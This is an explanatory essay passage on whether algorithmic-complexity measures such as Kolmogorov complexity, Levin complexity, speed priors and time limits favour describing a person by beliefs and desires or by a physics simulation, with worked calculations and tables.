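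How much these exceptions matter depends on which inputs the policy covers. An anaesthetic acts through the blood, so a policy that covers only sights and sounds can ignore it. The intentional description of a person also works in a far wider range of situations than that of a thermostat. A person in a cold house will move the lamp, put on a jumper or ring a heating engineer, and a single goal predicts all of these, while a list of reflexes would need a separate entry for each. Some exceptions still remain, and handling them makes the program longer, while leaving them out increases its misfit.

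### Why K cannot favour agents as a class

With 24 situations on one side and four goals on the other, the odds can strongly favour either class. The odds in favour of "agent" have a limit, however, if the learner considers every computable device and weights each by its length, as the universal prior does. For any agent, one of those devices consists of an interpreter, which is general code for turning beliefs and goals into actions, followed by a description of that agent's beliefs and goals. As Orseau and colleagues point out, describing an agent as a device therefore takes at most the interpreter's length in extra bits. If the interpreter takes c bits, M_d is at least 2⁻ᶜ × M_g, and the odds in favour of "agent" can never exceed 2ᶜ to one, however long the record.

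*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* illustrates such a detour with a version of the Python programming language in which the programmer must type every letter and digit ten times, except inside quotation marks. Python's exec command runs whatever text it receives, so the shortest version of nearly any program is the word exec with each letter typed ten times, followed by the ordinary program in quotation marks. This adds about 40 characters, whether the program has a hundred characters or a million.

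K can therefore favour agents over devices by at most c bits, and c depends on the programming language. In a language with a built-in planning instruction, c would be close to zero. A few hundred bits may decide the comparison on a short record, since the record of the triangle that switched balloons favoured the agent by only 49 bits, but they are negligible on a lifetime's record of about 1.7 × 10¹⁰ bits. Orseau and colleagues suggest a speed prior for devices, with a compensating correction for agents, partly because counting computation time greatly weakens the interpreter argument.

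The same trick works in reverse if any computable goal is allowed. An agent whose only goal is to do what a certain device would do behaves exactly like that device, and its description is only slightly longer. *Occam’s razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) makes a closely related argument about splitting a person's policy into a planner and a reward. The simplest splits include degenerate ones, such as a planner that blindly follows the policy paired with a reward that is always zero. The paper also argues that the splits people would find reasonable have high complexity, and concludes that a learner needs "normative assumptions" it cannot deduce from observations.

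The second step is weaker than the first. Any program that reproduces a human policy is probably long, so the complexity of a reasonable split doesn't count against it unless some other program for the same policy is shorter. If the shortest program did work by beliefs and desires, the degenerate splits would have to include that program to generate the policy, so they would be slightly longer. Even then, we could not use length to distinguish a planner that maximises a reward from one that minimises its negative. Comparing classes of programs therefore settles very little, and it is more useful to ask which individual program is the shortest.

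### Christiano's argument

Christiano argued in 2011 that the shortest description of a human may well be a description of the universe. If the universe is deterministic and has a short description, a program for one person's behaviour needs to add only a pointer to locate the person and a decoder to read off the behaviour, and neither grows as the record gets longer. A program based on beliefs and desires has to get longer with each further hour of behaviour, because beliefs and desires narrow down what a person will do without fixing every word. The description of the universe should therefore give the shorter program if the record is long enough.

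A learner that settled on this program would have learned nothing about the person in particular, since the program for the person's neighbour differs only in the pointer. It would still have to work out what the simulated brain wants, which is the original problem with much better data.

Christiano described further hazards of specifying a person by the shortest program. Another agent with far greater resources might be simulating the person, and if it could also alter the person's surroundings, it could control what the learner saw. A person who knew about the learner could act to influence its conclusions. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, which credits Christiano with the idea, adds that if the shortest program simulated a different universe whose inhabitants simulate ours, those inhabitants could have reasons to distort the predictions. Such a program would contain the inhabitants' goals,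 but the person's beliefs and desires would be no easier to find in it than in a direct simulation.

Only the main argument depends on the universe being deterministic with a short description. Determinism turns out to be unnecessary.

### A limit on the intentional program's advantage

Let x be the record, and let P(x) be the probability that the true laws and starting state produce x at the place and time the pointer gives. If C is the combined length of the laws, starting state, pointer and decoder, the microphysical description takes

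L_physics = C + log₂ 1/P(x)

An intentional program of length A that gives the record probability Q(x) takes

L_intentional = A + log₂ 1/Q(x) = A + log₂ 1/P(x) + log₂ P(x)/Q(x)

The last term does not fit with the others. If the learner has already recorded what the person saw and heard, both programs can use that record, and P and Q become probabilities conditional on those inputs.

Both lengths include the record's improbability under the true laws, log₂ 1/P(x), so it cancels, and the microphysical description is shorter whenever the misfit is greater than C − A. The cancellation also means that the most uncertain item in the whole-universe version, the bits that select the history that occurred, matters much less to the comparison, because an intentional program also has to encode the outcome wherever quantum chance affects what the person does.

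The intentional program's misfit could be negative by luck, but a large negative value is very improbable. *Entropy Concentration and the Empirical Coding Game* (2008) gives the no-hypercompression inequality. If data come from a distribution P, the probability that a code based on any other distribution Q beats P's own code by k bits or more is at most 2⁻ᵏ. Averaged over data from P, the ratio Q(x)/P(x) is at most 1, because the average is a sum of Q's probabilities. Since the ratio is also never negative, Markov's inequality implies that it reaches 2ᵏ, a saving of k bits, with probability at most 2⁻ᵏ.

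This rule holds only for a code fixed before seeing the data. Grünwald illustrates this with coin tosses. After seeing the tosses, anyone can design a code that represents the observed sequence by the single digit 1. A learner also chooses its intentional program after watching the person, but counting the program's own length, A, corrects for this. Averaging the predictions of every possible program, with weights 2⁻ᴬ, gives a single Q that is fixed in advance, and no program has a shorter total length than this Q gives. So, except with probability 2⁻ᵏ, no intentional program gives a total length k bits shorter than log₂ 1/P(x), however the learner chose it.

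The learner, or whoever set it to work, also picked the person afterwards. Some record in the universe is bound to compress unusually well by chance, and it might have been picked for that reason. A 326-bit pointer can specify any of 2³²⁶ places and times. Making the bound hold for all of them at once adds another 326 bits, so the pointer's length is counted twice. With k = 20, the probability that any intentional program is shorter than the microphysical description by more than C + 346 bits is below one in a million (own calculation).

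That is a fixed limit on how much shorter the intentional program can be, but nothing comparable limits how much longer it can be. An intentional program whose probabilities exactly matched the true ones would have no misfit, though, and could stay shorter forever. A simple list of beliefs and desires seems unlikely to achieve this, because it doesn't determine much of people's behaviour, including their exact words.

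The bound also assumes that people aren't extremely improbable. If the laws made people so improbable that even 2³²⁶ places would normally contain none, the microphysical description would need extra bits to select a history with people for the learner to watch. An intentional program might not need those bits. They could make C very large, but they belong in C because their number doesn't depend on how long the learner watches.

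### How long the crossover takes

We assume that C is 10⁶ bits and that the intentional program's misfit is 0.1 bit per second, about 1% of the rate at which Zheng and Meister think people process information. The misfit then reaches C after 10⁷ waking seconds, or about 174 days of 16 hours, and from that point the microphysical description is shorter. This calculation ignores the intentional program's own length, which could only make the crossover earlier.

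The result is sensitive to both figures (own calculations):

| Fixed cost of physics | Misfit of 0.01 bit per second | 0.1 bit per second | 1 bit per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁶ bits | 4.8 years | 174 days | 17 days |
| 10⁸ bits | more than 80 years | 48 years | 4.8 years |
| 10¹⁰ bits | more than 80 years | more than 80 years | more than 80 years |

A misfit of 0.1 bit per second is small. Suppose a person turns to a new goal every ten minutes, there are a thousand goals to choose from, and a time step lasts one second. Under the switching rule from the gridworld, each change takes up to about 41 bits to describe late in life, or 0.07 bit per second (own calculation). If the state of the brain determines when the changes happen, most of this is misfit, and badly predicted words add more.

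The estimate of the physics description's fixed length is much harder to defend. A million bits would hold the laws and the pointer many times over, but nobody has written the decoder, and specifying the chance events that led to people could take any number of bits. At a misfit of 0.1 bit per second, physics becomes the shorter description within an 80-year life only if its fixed length is below about 1.7 × 10⁸ bits, or 21 megabytes (own calculation). The argument that physics eventually gives the shorter description is therefore much stronger than any claim that it does so within one lifetime.

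A policy covers every possible input, so the length of a lifetime doesn't limit how much behaviour must be described. The fixed part of the physics program gets longer, since it now needs an interface and has to select a history that produced the right brain, but it stays finite. The intentional program's errors can accumulate over far more situations than anyone could live through. Unless that program matches the person's responses almost everywhere, the physics program is the shorter exact description of the policy.

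### If the universe has no short description

One reply is that the universe may not be simple, since the measured constants may never reduce to a formula and the starting state may be full of detail. *Complexity and Intelligence* objects instead that even a simple universe may not help. It argues that because all the quantum branches exist side by side, locating Earth among them takes about as much information as listing the positions of all its atoms, which would be something like 10⁵⁰ bits.

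That may be true of Earth in full detail, but a behaviour record needs much less. P(x) is a sum over every branch that contains the record, so the description doesn't need to single out one of them. Those branches can differ in the position of every pebble on Earth, as long as the person still orders the curry.

A better objection is that the starting state may be complicated. If it took 10²⁰ bits to write down everything about the early universe that matters to human lives, the whole-universe description would be longer than the record of any life, and so would any snapshot that listed the synapses. Christiano's argument would then fail for a single record. But a description in terms of beliefs and desires would still have to be shorter than tables of habits, statistical models of language and all the other ways of compressing behaviour, most of which contain no desires either.

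### If the learner has little data

A learner that has seen only a year of canteen meals will never arrive at physics. The simple model that separates meat from meatless dishes encodes the year in 3,374 bits. A physics program that took a million bits to state would need 296 years of meals to match the simple model on total length, even if it predicted every meal perfectly. This assumes that the simple model itself takes no bits to state (own calculation).

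The reply is less convincing for a learner that watches many people. They can all share the same laws, starting state and decoder, so each extra person adds only a pointer. With 1,000 people, a misfit of 0.1 bit per second for each would offset a fixed length of a million bits after about 3.7 waking hours (own calculation). A learner that also had to predict the weather or the motion of the planets might already have the laws of physics and could spread their length over even more predictions.

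The change would also be sudden. A learner that uses the universal prior gives some weight to every program that fits, and each bit of misfit in the intentional program doubles the weight of physics relative to it. At 0.1 bit per second, the odds would go from even to a million to one in 200 seconds (own calculation). The learner's forecasts would improve only slightly, so someone judging it by them might not notice that it had stopped relying on beliefs and desires.

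A short description in terms of beliefs and desires doesn't guarantee that the person has them. On the canteen data, describing the person as an agent who wants to avoid meat takes 3,381 bits, not counting the planner. Stating only that the person eats meat about once in a hundred meals takes 3,374 bits and needs no planner.

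## Charging for running time with Levin complexity and speed priors

Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time. It treats a program that simulates 13.8 billion years of cosmic history to determine what one person ate for lunch the same as an equally long program that finishes in a second. Christiano proposed counting computation as well as length. Whether this favors the intentional description depends on how many bits the simulation's running time adds.

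### One bit for every doubling

Levin complexity, named after the mathematician Leonid Levin and written Kt, adds the base-2 logarithm of a program's running time to its length and takes the smallest total. For a program of b bits that prints x in t steps,

Kt(x) = the minimum of b + log₂ t over all programs that print x

A 20-bit program that runs for 1,024 steps costs 30 bits, the same as a 25-bit program that runs for 32.

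The logarithm comes from Levin's universal search, a method of finding a program that prints x without knowing in advance how long the program is or how many steps it takes. Jürgen Schmidhuber's *The New AI* (2003) describes the search as a series of rounds. Each round divides a total time T among all programs in proportion to their prior probabilities, and T doubles after every unsuccessful round. With the weights of the universal prior, a program of b bits gets 2⁻ᵇ × T steps, so if it needs t steps, it finishes once T reaches about 2ᵇ × t. The base-2 logarithm of that number is b + log₂ t.

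Kt is therefore roughly the logarithm of the time this search takes to find x. The search takes twice as long if the program is one bit longer, because the program then gets half the share of the time, or if the program takes twice as long to run. Either change adds one bit to Kt.

How the search divides its time among programs matters a great deal. In *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*, Schmidhuber compares Levin's scheme with a simpler one that gives the first program on a list half of all steps, the second a quarter, the third an eighth, and so on. A 20-bit program might be about the millionth on the list, so the simpler scheme would give it 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ of the steps, while Levin's gives it about one in a million (own calculation).

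### From search to a prior

A speed prior is a probability distribution over data that favours programs that are both short and fast. Schmidhuber (2002), in *The Speed Prior*, built the first one from a variant of Levin's search called FAST, which runs every program instead of stopping at a solution. In phase i, FAST runs each program of b bits, for every b up to i, for 2ⁱ⁻ᵇ steps. A program therefore prints x in phase i exactly when b + log₂ t is at most i. Each phase takes about twice as long as the one before, so Schmidhuber gave it half the probability:

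S(x) = Σᵢ 2⁻ⁱ × (the sum of 2⁻ᵇ over programs that print x in phase i)

He derived this from the postulate that the total probability of all data that the best method cannot compute within t steps should be inversely proportional to t.

An equivalent procedure tosses a coin until it lands heads. If that takes i tosses, the procedure allows 2ⁱ steps of computation and starts the machine. Whenever the machine needs the next bit of its program, the procedure tosses the coin again to supply the bit and halves the allowance. S(x) is the probability that the output begins with x.

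This procedure counts length twice. A program of b bits halves the allowance b times, so running it for t steps requires an initial allowance of at least 2ᵇ × t, which has a probability of about 2⁻ᵇ/t. The tosses must also supply the right b bits, which has a probability of 2⁻ᵇ, so the program's weight is about 2⁻²ᵇ/t. *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Hutter and Leike, 2016) proves that this formula is correct up to a constant factor. The paper calls Schmidhuber's prior S_Fast and proposes another, S_Kt, which gives each program the weight 2⁻ᵇ/t and so penalizes length and running time exactly as Levin complexity does.

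| Prior | Weight of a program of b bits that runs for t steps | Program length that costs as much as doubling the time | Time to approximate the prior for n bits of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal prior | 2⁻ᵇ | none, since time is free | no program can compute it |
| S_Kt | 2⁻ᵇ/t | 1 bit | at most doubly exponential in n |
| S_Fast | 2⁻²ᵇ/t | half a bit | at most exponential in n |

Filan and colleagues also bound how badly a learner using S_Kt can predict. Let E be the expected number of errors made by an ideal predictor that knows the true probabilities. The learner's expected number of additional errors is at most

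2D + 2√(E × D)

where D is the average natural logarithm of the ratio between the data's true probability and its probability under S_Kt. If some program can estimate the true probabilities, up to a constant factor, in a time that is polynomial in n, then D grows no faster than log n. For data without any randomness, E is zero and the learner makes only about log n errors.

Filan and colleagues prove the same result for S_Fast only when the data contain no randomness. For random data, their bound on D is useless because S_Fast penalises length twice, which lets the bound grow in proportion to n. They suspect that no better result is true. This limitation matters for modelling people because their behaviour looks partly random to any model except a perfect physics simulation.

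Both priors are useful mainly for defining which description should be preferred, since neither gives a practical method of prediction. To show that no program can approximate S_Kt or S_Fast in polynomial time, Filan and colleagues consider a sequence in which each bit is the one the approximation assigns the lower probability. If the approximation ran in polynomial time, a program could also generate the sequence in polynomial time, and the approximation should then make only about log n errors in the first n bits. But it gets every bit wrong, which is a contradiction. *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) uses a fixed-length version of the speed prior that can be computed in finite time. A direct search would still be infeasible here, because if the physics program had a million bits, Levin's search would need at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰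 steps to reach it (own calculation).

### What the history of the universe costs

In *Computational capacity of the universe*, Lloyd estimates how many elementary operations all the matter in the universe could have performed since the universe began. He starts from the Margolus–Levitin theorem, which limits a physical system to 2E/πħ operations per second, where E is its energy above its lowest level and ħ is the reduced Planck constant. He multiplies the energy of the matter within the horizon by the age of the universe and divides by ħ, which gives about 10¹²⁰ operations. Including gravitational energy only doubles this.

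Simulating the whole history in 10¹²⁰ steps adds log₂ 10¹²⁰, or about 399 bits, to the length of the program (own calculation). At 0.1 bit per second, an intentional program accumulates that much misfit in 66 waking minutes. Over a lifetime its misfit comes to about 1.7 × 10⁸ bits, more than 400,000 times the addition for running time. In the earlier example, where the fixed parts of the physics program take a million bits, physics became the shorter description after 174 days. Levin complexity delays this by about an hour.

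10¹²⁰ is an upper limit on what the universe has computed, but Lloyd treats it as a lower limit on the work a quantum computer would need to simulate the universe directly. He leaves open how much overhead would come from simulating the known particles and forces, and gravity. Most of this uncertainty is unimportant because the charge grows only with the logarithm of the running time. A trillionfold overhead would add 40 bits. If the reference machine needed the square of the number of steps, the charge would double to 797 bits. Raising the charge to 1,000 bits would take an overhead factor of about 10¹⁸¹ (own calculations).

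Starting from a snapshot of the person saves little time by this measure. Lloyd's limit allows a 70 kg body about 10⁶² operations in 80 years, which adds 206 bits, 193 fewer than simulating the whole universe would add (own calculation). That saving is tiny compared with the 5 × 10¹⁴ bits needed to list the strengths of the person's synapses.

S_Fast helps the intentional description even less, because it adds the same 399 bits for time but counts every bit of misfit twice. The intentional program therefore falls behind by 399 bits in about 33 minutes instead of 66.

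A stronger penalty could reverse the result. Suppose a prior divided each program's weight by tᵏ instead of t, so that running the universe added 399 × k bits. To offset a lifetime's misfit of 1.7 × 10⁸ bits, k would have to be about 420,000, and somewhat higher because the intentional program also takes time to run (own calculation). Each doubling of any program's running time would then add 420,000 bits (about 52 kilobytes) to its penalty. A program that considered twice as many plans before choosing an action would have to make up that many bits elsewhere. No general reason for penalising time would lead to this value of k, so the designer would have to choose it to get the answer they wanted.

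The prediction bound for S_Kt limits how many more errors the learner makes than the ideal predictor. Assume again that the fixed parts of the physics program take a million bits, that its running time adds 399, and that the person's record has 1.7 × 10¹⁰ bits. D is then at most about 693,000. If the ideal predictor got a billion bits of the record wrong, the learner would get at most about 54 million more wrong, 0.3% of the record (own calculation). An intentional program with a constant rate of misfit cannot account for predictions that stay this close to ideal as the record grows. However, the bound does not show which programs produce the predictions, and other fast programs might do as well as the physics program.

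Filan and colleagues prove for the speed prior S_Kt, as Schmidhuber had for S_Fast, that only the fastest programs matter in the long run. If one program prints the first n bits of an endless sequence in f(n) steps, the combined weight of programs whose running time grows faster than f(n) shrinks to nothing by comparison. This would rule out the universe simulation only if a faster program of fixed length printed the whole sequence without error. An intentional program cannot do this if it needs more bits of correction for each further hour of behaviour.

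The conclusion also holds for policies. Printing responses to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs multiplies the running time of both programs by 2¹⁰⁰⁰, which adds 1,000 bits to each program's time penalty and leaves the difference between them unchanged. That difference depends only on the ratio of the times they take for a single response. For a universe simulation, even one restarted from the beginning for every input, this again adds only a few hundred bits, while the intentional program's misfit accumulates over all the inputs.

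### Searching for the person

Counting running time makes a larger difference when a program replaces information with a search. Suppose intelligent life is so improbable that only one possible history in 2ⁿ contains people. Under K, the program can find such a history without the n bits needed to specify it, by generating histories one after another and stopping at the first that passes a test for people. Only the test adds to its length. Under Kt, trying 2ⁿ histories multiplies the running time by about 2ⁿ, which adds about n bits, as many as the program would need to specify the history directly.

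If n were a billion, the physics program's total would then exceed the intentional program's misfit over a whole lifetime, although under K a search would add far fewer bits. Since nobody knows how improbable people are, this may be the most important consequence of charging for time. S_Fast weakens this effect, because a search saves 2n bits for length and adds only n for time.

The program can still search for a person within a single history with almost no effect on its complexity. The pointer discussed earlier picks out one of about 10⁹⁸ combinations of a cubic metre and a second. A program that simulates the universe already takes 10¹²⁰ steps, so it could examine each combination for 10²¹ steps without doubling its running time (own calculation). The search could save at most the pointer's 326 bits, and only if a test that singles out the right person took fewer bits than that.

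The earlier formula for the length of the physics description includes log₂ 1/P(x), where P(x) is the probability of the record under the true laws. Calculating P(x) by summing over every possible history could take exponentially many steps. The program can avoid this by drawing the chance events in the person's life from a pseudorandom generator, a short procedure that turns a starting number, or seed, into a long sequence that looks random. About 2ⁿ × P(x) of the 2ⁿ possible n-bit seeds should reproduce the record, so a seed a little longer than log₂ 1/P(x) bits is usually enough. The program includes that seed and simulates only one history, which keeps the charge for time near 399 bits (own calculation, assuming that a classical machine can simulate the laws efficiently).

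### Exact quantum simulation

That last assumption may be false. Describing the state of n qubits, or two-level quantum systems, generally takes 2ⁿ numbers, because qubits can be entangled, in which case listing each qubit's state separately doesn't capture the state of the whole. A classical computer that updates all these numbers needs at least 2ⁿ steps. Some methods add up possible paths instead, which saves memory but still takes exponential time in general. No fast general method is known, though nobody has proved that one is impossible.

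The logarithm of 2ⁿ is n, so the charge now grows with the size of the simulated system. Lloyd estimates 10⁹⁰ bits for the matter in the universe, so simulating it exactly on a classical machine would add about that many bits, far more than it would take to print every human record ever made. Simulating just the person's body, at one qubit per atom, would add 7 × 10²⁷ bits. In the running example, physics loses its lifetime advantage once the simulation has to treat about 1.67 × 10⁸ qubits as a single entangled system. At one qubit per atom, that is a cube of water about 120 nanometres across, roughly the size of a flu virus (own calculations).

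Using a quantum reference machine lowers the charge again. According to Lloyd, quantum computers can simulate any system whose parts interact only locally, using as many bits as the system has and a number of operations proportional to the time simulated. The charge is then 399 bits plus the logarithm of the overhead. The machine's measurements produce each history with its true probability, so random outcomes need no special treatment.

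The choice of machine therefore matters far more than it did for K. The invariance theorem limits how much a change of language can affect K to a constant, the length of an interpreter. Kt also counts the interpreter's running time. If one machine can simulate another by raising the number of steps to some fixed power, the time term is multiplied by at most that power. But if the simulation takes exponential time, as it apparently does when a classical machine simulates a quantum one, the time term can go from 399 bits to 10⁹⁰ bits.

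There is a case for counting steps on either a quantum or a classical machine. Lloyd argues that the fundamental interactions can themselves perform universal quantum computation, so a classical machine misrepresents which processes are hard in our universe. But today's learners run on classical hardware, so a penalty based on the computation they actually do would count classical steps. Someone who chose the classical machine for that reason would probably prefer a fixed limit on running time, since a learner that cannot run for 2¹⁰⁰ steps cannot run for 10¹²⁰ either.

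### Approximate simulation

Even on a classical machine, the huge running-time penalty applies only to exact simulation. An approximate program only has to assign good probabilities to the person's actions. A program that tracks atoms using simplified laws is still a physics program, and it contains no beliefs or desires.

Suppose a physics simulation gives each of the body's 7 × 10²⁷ atoms a definite position, updates it every femtosecond (10⁻¹⁵ seconds) and uses a thousand steps for each update. Simulating eighty years then takes about 2 × 10⁵⁵ steps. Simulating 10⁸⁰ atoms the same way from the beginning of the universe until now takes about 4 × 10¹¹⁵. The table compares the penalties for running time (own calculations, with Lloyd's estimates where named).

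| Simulation | Bits added for running time |
|---|---|
| A body for 80 years, approximate, on a classical machine | 184 |
| All atoms in the observable universe, approximate, on a classical machine | 384 |
| The universe at Lloyd's 10¹²⁰ operations, on a quantum machine | 399 |
| A body, exact, on a classical machine | about 7 × 10²⁷ |
| The universe, exact, on a classical machine | about 10⁹⁰ |
| *For comparison: an intentional program's misfit over a lifetime* | *1.7 × 10⁸* |

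Some chemistry depends on entangled electrons, and a simulation that tracked only definite positions would get it wrong. Quantum Frontiers' *Quantum computing in the second quantum century* (2025) gives the example of the two-dimensional Fermi–Hubbard model, a simplified picture of materials that superconduct at high temperatures. Such systems can be hard to simulate in more than one dimension when their particles are strongly entangled.

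A program can treat small entangled groups exactly and approximate the connections between them. If there are N groups of m qubits, each update takes about N × 2ᵐ steps, so the groups add log₂ N + m bits to the running-time penalty, rather than the N × m bits for simulating all the qubits jointly. For 10³⁰ groups of 100 qubits, that is about 200 bits (own calculation). The penalty would be much larger for a single group of many millions of qubits whose shared entanglement affects what the person does. A warm, wet brain is unlikely to contain such a group, because contact with the surroundings quickly destroys entanglement of that sort, and neuroscientists routinely model neurons with classical equations.

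Approximation adds length to the description, because the program needs rules for deciding what to approximate and the approximation adds misfit. A misfit of 0.01 bit per second during the person's life would reduce the simulation's advantage over an intentional program with a misfit of 0.1 bit per second by only a tenth. Errors about the time before the person's birth may be more serious. Suppose that 10¹² earlier chance events helped to determine the person's record, and that wrong probabilities add an average of 0.001 bit for each. The approximate program would then need an extra 10⁹ bits to select the right history, about six times the intentional program's misfit over a lifetime (own calculation, with both figures assumed for illustration).

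The exponential running time of exact physics therefore favours the intentional description only if no classical approximation is good enough, whether it starts from the early universe or from a short description of the person. Nobody has shown that every such approximation fails, and nobody has written one for a human being, so the comparison on a classical machine remains unsettled. Even if exact physics clearly lost, the intentional description would still have to beat approximate physics and every other fast way of predicting behaviour.

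### Schmidhuber's predictions about the physical world

Schmidhuber applied the speed prior to the whole universe, assuming that a deterministic program computes it and that the prior gives the probability of each possible history. In *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* he argues that any programmer running all universes would have limited resources and would sensibly choose the fastest method, so observers should expect to live in a universe that takes little computation. In *The New AI* he predicts that the probability of the universe lasting 2ⁿ times as long as it already has is at most 2⁻ⁿ. He also predicts that apparently random events come from a fast pseudorandom generator, and that neither algorithms that rely on truly random inputs from the environment nor large quantum computers will scale well.

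Schmidhuber suggests looking for the generator in beta decay, the process by which a neutron turns into a proton, an electron and an antineutrino, and in measurements of distant particles with correlated spins. He admits that failing to find a pattern would prove little, since the second billion bits of π look random although a very short program computes them. He considers the prediction verifiable, but not necessarily refutable within a time fixed in advance.

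The prediction of pseudorandomness depends heavily on counting length twice, as S_Fast does. Under S_Fast, a particular sequence of 1,000 truly random outcomes has a weight of about 2⁻²⁰⁰⁰. All 2¹⁰⁰⁰ such sequences together have a probability of only about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, so a fast generator would be far more probable. Under S_Kt, each sequence has a weight of about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ divided by the running time, and all of them together have a probability of around one in a thousand (own calculation, ignoring constant factors). Someone who accepts Levin's penalty for running time but counts length only once has little reason to expect a hidden generator behind beta decay.

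If there were such a generator, physics would become a better description of people. A program that contained the generator and its seed would predict the outcomes that other programs treat as chance. The earlier example assumed that quantum chance fixed one in a thousand bits of a lifetime's record. The physics program would no longer need 1.7 × 10⁷ bits to specify those outcomes, but an intentional program would still have to encode them.

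Recent experiments bear more directly on the prediction about quantum computers. Schmidhuber bases it on the argument that large quantum computations would require exponentially growing resources from whatever classical process computes the universe. Quantum Frontiers describes experiments on quantum processors in the regime that is hard for classical computers, including work by a Google team that suggests such experiments might help infer the structure of molecules from nuclear magnetic resonance data. These experiments are evidence against the view that quantum devices would fail as soon as their computations became hard for classical machines.

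The speed prior itself gives much weaker grounds for expecting failure at that scale. A classical process that had already taken 10¹²⁰ steps could simulate a device of nearly 400 fully entangled qubits without doubling its total running time, so the penalty for the extra time would at most halve the probability of the device's success (own calculation). Even a calculation far beyond every supercomputer on Earth can be tiny compared with 10¹²⁰ steps. A stronger test would be a reliable machine with thousands of qubits running a computation that has no classical shortcut. If 1,000 qubits required 2¹⁰⁰⁰ classical steps, the prior would give the machine's success a probability of only about 2⁻⁶⁰¹.

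Such a machine would be strong evidence against Schmidhuber's account of where the universe came from. It would matter much less to a learner that uses a classical speed prior only to rank descriptions of a person. Suppose the person spent a career reading and acting on results from the 1,000-qubit machine. Simulating the machine exactly would take about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps per run, which adds a penalty of about 1,000 bits, and a billion runs would raise the penalty by only 30 bits. An intentional program with a misfit of 0.1 bit per second would accumulate 1,030 bits of misfit in less than three hours (own calculation).

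## Fixed time limits and what a bounded predictor gains

Levin complexity adds a bit for each doubling of the running time but never rules a program out. Real machines do rule programs out, because a program that needs more steps than the machine can perform never delivers a prediction. Time-bounded complexity reflects this. For a limit of T steps,

Kᵀ(x) = the length of the shortest program that prints x within T steps

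Levin complexity gives the same score to a 20-bit program that runs for 1,024 steps and a 25-bit program that runs for 32. With a limit of 1,000 steps, only the 25-bit program counts, no matter how short the slower program is.

A fixed time limit can exclude the simulated universe without any adjustment, whereas a designer had to multiply the penalty on running time by about 420,000 to get the same result. The approximate simulation of the observable universe took about 4 × 10¹¹⁵ steps, and even a program that followed only the atoms now in the Earth would take about 4 × 10⁸⁵ (own calculation, on the same assumptions). Any limit below 4 × 10⁸⁵ steps excludes both, and no foreseeable machine could run that many. Simulations that start from a detailed snapshot of the person run faster, but the snapshot is far longer than the record of a life. So for a single behaviour record, a fixed limit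 removes the program that worried Christiano, though the shortest remaining program may not work from beliefs and desires.

How many bits a time limit adds to the shortest description depends on the data. In 1988 the physicist Charles Bennett introduced a measure of this called logical depth. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the number of steps that a nearly optimal program needs to produce a given string, where "nearly optimal" means at most s bits longer than the shortest program, for a chosen s. A sequence of coin tosses is shallow, because its shortest description lists the tosses and runs quickly. The string 0001 repeated 2,500 times is shallow too. A table of the best move in every chess position is probably deep, since the obvious short program has to search through the whole game.

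If an object's depth at allowance s is greater than T, then Kᵀ(x) is more than K(x) + s, because no program within s bits of the shortest finishes within time T. In the running example, the physics program is about 1.7 × 10⁸ bits shorter than the intentional program over a lifetime. If no other fast program were shorter than the intentional one, the record would be very deep, and a time limit would lengthen its shortest description by about that many bits. Nobody has shown that any human record is deep, which would require ruling out every program that is both short and fast.

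### Printing the data and predicting them

Time-bounded complexity still ignores the work of finding the right program. Pseudorandom generators show how much difference this makes. A cryptographic generator stretches a short seed into a long string that no polynomial-time test can tell from coin tosses with more than a negligible advantage. (A test runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length.) Jax, a library for numerical computing, generates random numbers by encrypting 1, 2, 3 and so on, with the seed as the key.

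Suppose such a generator turns a 256-bit seed into a million bits. The generator and the seed together form a short description of the string that also runs fast, so the string's time-bounded complexity is low. But someone who sees the string without the seed can't predict the next bit noticeably better than by guessing, and has no fast way to compress the string.

Finzi and colleagues therefore put the limit on predictors. In their definition, a model with time limit T must be able to do two things within T steps. It must draw samples from its probability distribution, and it must calculate the probability of any data presented to it. They prove that if a generator stretches k bits into n, the average number of bits a polynomial-time model needs to encode the output, H, satisfies

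n − 2 − nε(k) < H ≤ n + c

where ε(k) is the negligible advantage and c is a constant. With unlimited time, k bits would be enough on average, apart from the length of the generator. The theorem assumes that such generators exist, which cryptographers believe but have not proved. It also depends on the budget. Trying every 256-bit seed would take about 10⁷⁷ attempts, which is hopeless for any real computer but a tiny fraction of the 10¹²⁰ operations that Lloyd allows the universe (own calculation).

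A fixed time limit makes a physics program look worse. The program could include a seed that produced the right chance events, but finding that seed would take about 1/P(x) runs, where P(x) is the probability of the record. A physics-based predictor would also have to work out the state of the person's brain from behaviour, which reveals only about ten bits a second.

An experiment by Finzi and colleagues shows how quickly the computation needed for prediction grows when causes are hidden. They used an elementary cellular automaton, a row of cells that are each 0 or 1. At every step, a cell's new value depends on its own value and those of its two neighbours. They ran rule 30, one of the 256 possible rules, for four steps on 32 cells and trained neural networks to predict the result from the starting row, with up to five of the starting cells hidden. With h cells hidden, the networks' remaining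 error settled at h bits, as it should, but the computation needed to reach that level grew exponentially with h, as it would if a network were testing all 2ʰ possibilities. Generating the data took the same four steps however many cells were hidden.

### The computing power needed to emulate a brain

Whether a simulation fits within a fixed time limit depends on how detailed it is. In *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated the operations per second needed to run a human brain in real time at several levels of detail. A data centre with half a million AI chips, each performing 2 × 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second, would have a theoretical peak of about 10²¹ operations a second. The last two columns compare the estimates with such a machine (own calculations).

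| What the emulation tracks | Operations per second | Real time at 10²¹ operations per second? | Time to run 80 years of life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ | yes | 42 minutes |
| Spikes of individual neurons | 10¹⁸ | yes | 29 days |
| Electrical activity within neurons | 10²² | no, a tenth of real speed | 800 years |
| Concentrations of metabolites | 10²⁵ | no | 800,000 years |
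| Concentrations of proteins | 10²⁶ | no | 8 million years |
| Single molecules moving at random | 10⁴³ | no | 8 × 10²³ years |

These figures cover only processing. They assume that the chips spend all their time calculating instead of moving data, and that somebody has already measured the brain in enough detail.

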